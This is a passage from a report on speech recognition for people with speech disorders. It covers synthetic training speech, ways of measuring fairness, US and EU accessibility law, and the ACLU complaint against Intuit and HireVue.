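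| Czech teenager | Altered typical speech | CER | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| TORGO, eight speakers | Cloned voices | WER | 24.4% | 25.1% |
| Mandarin, seven speakers | Text-to-speech | CER | 33.6% | 33.7% |

The clearest gains are for the Hungarian man. In *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion* (2025), researchers used several methods to generate speech at different levels of severity. Synthetic speech removed 17–18% of the errors in two different recognisers, though the figures in the table are the researchers' best results and may slightly overstate the benefit. They had only 195 real sentences for training, so extra wording could help a lot.

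On TORGO, cloned voices partly substituted for real recordings. Whisper's word error rate was 31.6% without fine-tuning, 26.0% after training on clones alone and 24.4% after training on real speech. Training on both gave slightly worse results than real speech alone overall, but better results for the three speakers with moderate to severe dysarthria (37.5% compared with 42.2%). With so few speakers, these differences are uncertain.

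The WER was lowest with 15 hours of cloned speech and rose to 28.4% with 50 hours, possibly because the recogniser was learning the generator's quirks. One man's clones were much less consistent than most of the others, and training on clones raised his WER from 23.8% to 33.3%. Training on real recordings also raised his WER, to 27.0%, so poor imitation can't be the only reason.

The Mandarin result comes from Muller and colleagues' work on CANDOR. Their recogniser had a character error rate of 4.7% on synthetic test speech and 33.7% on real dysarthric speech. The researchers made the synthetic test speech with their own generator, which altered healthy people's voices to sound dysarthric. The synthetic test therefore measured how well the recogniser transcribed speech from the same generator that had produced much of its training data.

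The two tests used different speakers and sentences, so not all of the gap comes from the difference between synthetic and real speech. Comparing two stages of training gives stronger evidence that gains on synthetic speech may not carry over to real speech. Adding text-to-speech cut the error rate on synthetic test speech by 3.3 percentage points but made no detectable difference on real speech, though there were so few real speakers that a change of up to 1.5 points is still possible.

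Muller and colleagues cite a similar result from another team, whose synthetic speech cut the word error rate on TORGO from 60% to 17%, but the same approach gave error rates of 96% or more on other collections.

### Why imitation adds little about new speakers

A speech generator can combine the patterns it has learned in new ways, but it can't predict how a person absent from its training recordings distorts their speech. Suppose it clones the voices of eight people, none of whom turns /s/ into a sound like /h/. Even a thousand hours of its synthetic speech are unlikely to include that error, so the recogniser won't have been trained on it when a new user says "sand".

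Synthetic speech can add new sentences in voices that have already been recorded, so it suits personal models. It can also reproduce a known speech pattern in many voices, so that a recogniser learns the pattern separately from any one person's voice. Both uses could help a new user whose speech resembles that of someone in the training data.

One apparent exception comes from Singh and colleagues, who tested their TORGO models on 500 SAP recordings from 58 people whose voices they had not cloned. Training on cloned speech cut the WER from 14.5% to 12.8%, while training on real TORGO speech left it almost unchanged at 14.4%. The gain was largest for speakers with cerebral palsy, whose WER fell from 54.7% to 41.6%. They point out that most of the cloned speakers also had cerebral palsy.

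The wording of the training sentences may also have helped. The clones read sentences from audiobooks, and the SAP test used sentences from novels, whereas TORGO's real recordings repeat a small set of prompts. The researchers removed sentences that appeared in both training and test material, but the style was still similar. They did not train a model on the same sentences in ordinary voices, so the improvement could come partly from the text rather than the imitated dysarthria.

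A converter trained on English can make Mandarin speech slower or less distinct, but English recordings contain no examples of how dysarthria affects the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. Developers would need recordings of Mandarin speakers with dysarthria to learn that.

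## How should fairness be measured, and what does the law require?

The two most useful measures of fairness are the error rate of the worst-served group and the share of people who get usable results. The gap in error rates between groups can mislead, because it also narrows when a recogniser gets worse for people with typical speech. Disability law in the United States and the European Union often requires a way to use technology without speaking, but it sets no minimum accuracy for recognising disordered speech.

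### Gaps, ratios and the worst-served group

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 studies and finds that researchers most often report a separate error rate for each group. To compare two groups, researchers can subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other, and the gap can shrink by one measure while growing by the other. On Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) recordings, the word error rate (WER) at severity 1 was 29.1% with wav2vec 2.0 and 4.4% with the much newer Qwen3-ASR. At severity 4, the rates were 77.5% and 47.7%. From the older model to the newer one, the difference between the two severity levels fell from 48.4 to 43.3 percentage points, but the ratio rose from 2.7 to 10.8.

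Ratios become erratic when a recogniser makes few errors on typical speech. If that error rate falls from 4% to 2% and the rate for other speakers stays the same, the ratio doubles. Lin and colleagues also describe a pass-or-fail version, in which the ratio must stay within a set limit, and measures of spread across many groups, such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A company could improve its result on any of these measures by making its recogniser worse for the people it serves best.

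The error rate of the worst-served group doesn't have this flaw, because it falls only if recognition improves for that group. This measure follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging a society by how well its worst-off members do. But the result depends on how finely researchers divide people. Qwen3-ASR's worst group in the SAP test, severity 5, had only ten utterances. Dividing people by both condition and severity would create even smaller groups, and some would look very bad by chance.

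### A score that can reward worse service

Some researchers combine accuracy and equality in one number. Bhattacharjee, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Evaluation of Edge-AI Implementation for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech ASR*, use this fairness score (FS):

FS = −α × average error − β × disparity

The average error is the mean of the error rates for typical and disordered speech, and the disparity is the difference between them. The weights α and β set how much the average error and the disparity count toward the score. The best possible score is zero.

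The table applies the formula to three invented systems, with both weights set to 1.

| System | Error on typical speech | Error on disordered speech | Average | Disparity | Ratio | FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 17.5 | 25 | 6 | −42.5 |
| B | 20% | 30% | 25 | 10 | 1.5 | −35 |
| C | 2% | 20% | 11 | 18 | 10 | −29 |

System B scores better than A, although it is no more accurate for people with disordered speech and makes four times as many errors for everyone else. System C is more accurate than A for both groups and has the best score, but it has the worst ratio. Only B would pass a rule that allowed a ratio of up to 2.

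If e₁ is the error rate for typical speech and e₂ is the higher rate for disordered speech, the formula becomes

FS = (β − α/2) × e₁ − (β + α/2) × e₂

With both weights at 1, each extra percentage point of error on typical speech raises the score by half a point. Worse recognition of typical speech improves the score whenever β is more than half of α. If β is exactly half of α, the score depends only on the error rate of the worse-served group.

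Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the score to recordings of children aged 9 to 13. Some had a cleft lip and palate, a gap that forms before birth and can make speech nasal and weaken consonants. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on five mixtures of 280 recordings and tested each model on 264 recordings of other children. The table shows WERs for the two models with the best fairness scores.

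| Test speech | Trained on healthy and cleft speech | Trained on cleft speech only |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4.80% | 6.00% |
| Mild | 6.72% | 9.88% |
| Moderate | 25.59% | 18.50% |
| Severe | 54.96% | 58.26% |
| All | 22.72% | 22.82% |
| Fairness score | −23.50 | −22.85 |

The model trained only on cleft speech had the better fairness score, even though it made more errors on healthy, mild and severe speech. Its disparity between healthy speech and the average of the three cleft groups was 1.4 points smaller, and extra errors on healthy speech account for 1.2 of those points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not give the score's two weights, but the scores match weights of 0.5 each, with the overall WER in place of the average error.

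The two models were almost equally accurate. The published percentages are consistent with a 999-word test in which one model made 227 errors and the other 228. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference, since the original Whisper had a word error rate of 62.5%. Every model still got more than half the words wrong for severely affected children.

### Equal errors or adequate service?

Aiming for equal error rates holds a company to the same standard for disabled customers as for everyone else, and leaves less room to excuse poor results as inevitable. But if someone's "bill" and "pill" sound identical, a recogniser can equalise the rates only by making more errors on typical speech.

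Nobody knows where that limit lies for most speakers. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* notes that personal models sometimes do better than human listeners. A company therefore can't justify a high error rate just by showing that strangers would do no better.

Adequate service is a more workable aim. It is measured by how many people can do what they want with the recogniser, so the result depends on the task. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) set a target of interpreting 80% of a person's assistant commands correctly. The standard recogniser met this target for none of the 20 people tested. An improved starting model met it for two, and personalising the software with 50 of each person's own recordings raised that to 12. The median success rate after personalisation was above 80% at every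 level of severity, so the medians alone would not show that eight people still fell short.

A threshold can also be too strict. Tobin and Tomanek set different WER targets for different uses, including 15% for home automation. *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022) warns that developers who rely on WER alone may hold back models that would be useful to people with speech impairments. It proposes adding a meaning-based score.

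Counting people above a threshold misses improvements that don't reach it, such as cutting someone's WER from 90% to 40%, and can tempt developers to concentrate on those who are just short of the target. The count therefore works best alongside the error rate of the worst-served group.

Word error rate doesn't capture every kind of unfairness. Lin and colleagues point out that a system can disadvantage people by cutting them off, even if it would have recognised their words. They also question tests that compare a recogniser's output with transcripts edited to remove stuttering, because speakers may not want their speech represented that way.

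In a job interview, the decision matters more than the transcript. One test, called equal opportunity, requires that qualified candidates have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to:

P(pass | qualified, typical speech) = P(pass | qualified, disordered speech)

If 45 of 50 qualified candidates with typical speech pass, but only 30 of 50 qualified candidates with disordered speech do, the system fails the equal opportunity test by 30 percentage points. Demographic parity instead compares the groups' pass rates among all candidates, qualified or not. Lin and colleagues explain that a useful system cannot satisfy both demographic parity and a stricter version of equal opportunity if the groups have different shares of qualified candidates.

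Both tests assume that someone has measured qualification fairly. Lin and colleagues cite interview software that rates candidates partly on pauses and intonation, and sometimes advises them to speak more fluently. If the job doesn't require fluent speech, a more accurate version of that software would only be more consistent in penalising people who stutter.

### What the law requires now

The table separates duties that already apply from those that start later. None of them includes a maximum error rate for disordered speech.

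| Law | When it applies | Does it require an alternative to voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Now | Sometimes, depending on the person and situation |
| Section 508 (US federal agencies) | Now | Yes |
| European Accessibility Act | Since 28 June 2025, for listed products and services | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 | Only through EU accessibility law |
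| EU AI Act, AI built into regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | Only through EU accessibility law |

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans discrimination by employers, state and local governments, and businesses that serve the public. Employers must provide reasonable accommodations, which could mean typed answers or a human interviewer in place of an automated one. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC’s Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* explains that the ban also covers procedures that look neutral but discriminate unintentionally. An employer could therefore break the law by relying on a recogniser that works badly for some applicants. But applicants have to show how the system affected them, because no error rate makes a recogniser automatically illegal.

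Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers technology that US federal agencies buy, develop or use. If people control that technology by speech, the Section 508 standards require at least one way to operate it without speaking. The law does not apply to a smart speaker that someone buys for their home.

The European Union's European Accessibility Act covers more everyday products and services, including new computers, smartphones, cash machines, ticket machines and e-readers, as well as consumer banking, online shopping and phone services. A product that uses speech must offer alternatives to speech and vocal input. It must also give people enough time to respond and some flexibility in that time, which could help those whose devices cut them off. If it identifies people by biometrics, such as a voiceprint, it must offer another method.

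The Act also requires alternatives to fine hand movements, but separately from the rule on speech. So a company might offer touch as the alternative to speech and speech as the alternative to touch, which would leave out people who can use neither. But the Act also requires products to connect to assistive technologies, which could include eye control.

The Act has other gaps. It does not name smart speakers, so whether it covers one depends on what the device does. Its list of consumer services does not include software that employers use to interview applicants. Service providers with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of no more than €2 million are exempt, and other companies can argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden. Some older self-service machines may stay in use for up to 20 years.

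The Act requires services that answer 112, the European emergency number, to accept text as well as voice, although countries may delay this until June 2027. This would help someone who can type but whose speech the operator can't understand.

### The postponed duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds an accessibility duty for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring but not ordinary dictation apps. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for uses such as employment and education until 2 December 2027. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products.

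Article 16(l) of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to comply with two existing accessibility laws, the European Accessibility Act and an earlier directive on public-sector websites and apps. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* explains that the article adds no technical standard and applies where a system already falls within those laws. On that reading, interview software sold to a private employer could be high-risk and still not be subject to the accessibility duty.

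Article 16(l) of the Act could also be read more broadly, as extending accessibility requirements to every high-risk system. Recital 80, which explains the rule's purpose, calls full compliance with those requirements essential and states that developers should build it into the design. Courts have not been able to settle the question because the duty does not apply yet.

Other articles of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in their instructions. Where appropriate, developers will also have to describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. This could lead a developer to report accuracy for people with speech disorders, but the Act does not mention them or set a minimum accuracy figure.

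### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A Colorado case shows how hard it can be to prove that a speech recogniser harmed someone. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent. The complaint is against Intuit, which makes tax software, and HireVue, which sells a video interview system.

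D.K. had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons and received bonuses each year. In 2024 she applied to become a seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record answers to about a dozen questions on HireVue's system. She asked for captions typed by a person. According to the ACLU, Intuit told her that the system had subtitles she could turn on, but she found no such option and had to rely on less accurate automatic captions from her browser.

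Intuit rejected D.K.'s application, and a later feedback email advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". The ACLU argues that HireVue's software probably transcribed her speech badly and then scored the faulty transcript. It cites a 2024 study in which speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, but the complaint contains no test of HireVue's system on D.K.'s voice.

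Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment" and that the complaint rested on a mistaken assumption about the technology. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, the argument about automated scoring fails, but the claim about captions could still succeed because it concerns whether D.K. could follow the questions.

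The ACLU also describes an earlier problem that doesn't involve HireVue. Intuit used software to check how closely staff followed a script on customer calls, and D.K. scored poorly because the software misrecognised her words. Her supervisors said they could do nothing to score her more accurately, and Intuit moved her from calls to text chat. If this account is correct, recognition errors changed her job, a harm that surveys of voice assistants would miss.

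The complaint appears to be unresolved. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and neither agency appears to have announced one.

Federal enforcement has weakened since the ACLU filed the complaint. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the EEOC planned to close nearly all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination. Workers would receive letters allowing them to sue in federal court within 90 days. Mondaq says charges that also allege intentional discrimination may continue. The ACLU says Intuit deliberately ignored D.K.'s earlier warning about HireVue, so the EEOC may have kept her charge open, but its status is unclear. Colorado enforces its own law and can continue regardless of what the EEOC does.

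The EEOC has also withdrawn its 2022 guidance on AI and the ADA (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Federal agencies had warned in 2022 that voice analysis could make it harder for people with speech impairments to get hired (LFLegal, *In 2022 US Government Agencies Warned about Artificial Intelligence Hiring Tech*). The ADA has not changed, and HR Dive cites lawyers who say employers can be liable for discrimination caused by another company's software.

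In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California to investigate Criteria Corporation, another seller of hiring tests. The ACLU mainly objects to a test of emotional intelligence that may exclude autistic applicants, but it also warns that AI video interviews may work less well for disabled people.

### Should companies have to report accuracy by disability?

None of these laws yet requires companies to publish error rates for people with speech disorders. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits cover sex, race and ethnicity rather than disability.

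Customers would benefit from accuracy figures for each group of speakers. Microsoft, for example, left these out when it announced improvements to its speech service. Employers need them too if they can be liable for an interview system whose accuracy they have no way to check. Publishing them would also give companies a reason to improve accuracy for small groups, whose results barely affect an overall average.

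Some of the necessary arrangements already exist. SAP's five sponsors all receive its recordings, and its challenges provide a model for testing recognisers on recordings kept hidden from entrants. In Europe, service providers must already explain in their terms and conditions, or a similar document, how they meet accessibility requirements. Lawmakers could require them to include error rates in that explanation.

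One objection is that the figures could mislead if a company tested very few people or chose the scoring rules and severity scale that suited it best. If every company used the same test for years, developers might tune their systems to it without improving them for speakers outside the test.

Testing also requires health information, which privacy law restricts. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act eases this problem in Europe by widening the legal grounds for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But it doesn't fix the shortage of recordings. A company that sells a Portuguese recogniser would struggle to find enough speakers with speech disorders for a reliable test, and a small company might drop its voice feature rather than pay for the test.

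Most of these objections apply more strongly to a legal minimum for accuracy than to publishing error rates. A minimum might keep a product off the market even though it helps people with mild disorders, whereas a published error rate lets customers decide. Publication could still do harm if a company used a good result as an excuse to remove buttons or typing, so the duty to provide alternatives should remain even when companies report their results.

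A reporting rule could start with large companies and English, where recordings are most plentiful. It could require companies to report results by condition and severity on a shared hidden test. They would also report the number of speakers, the error rate for the worst-served group and the share of speakers for whom the system meets a target for a particular task. An independent body would need to run the test. The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) has the most suitable recordings, but five of the companies that would have to report also fund it.
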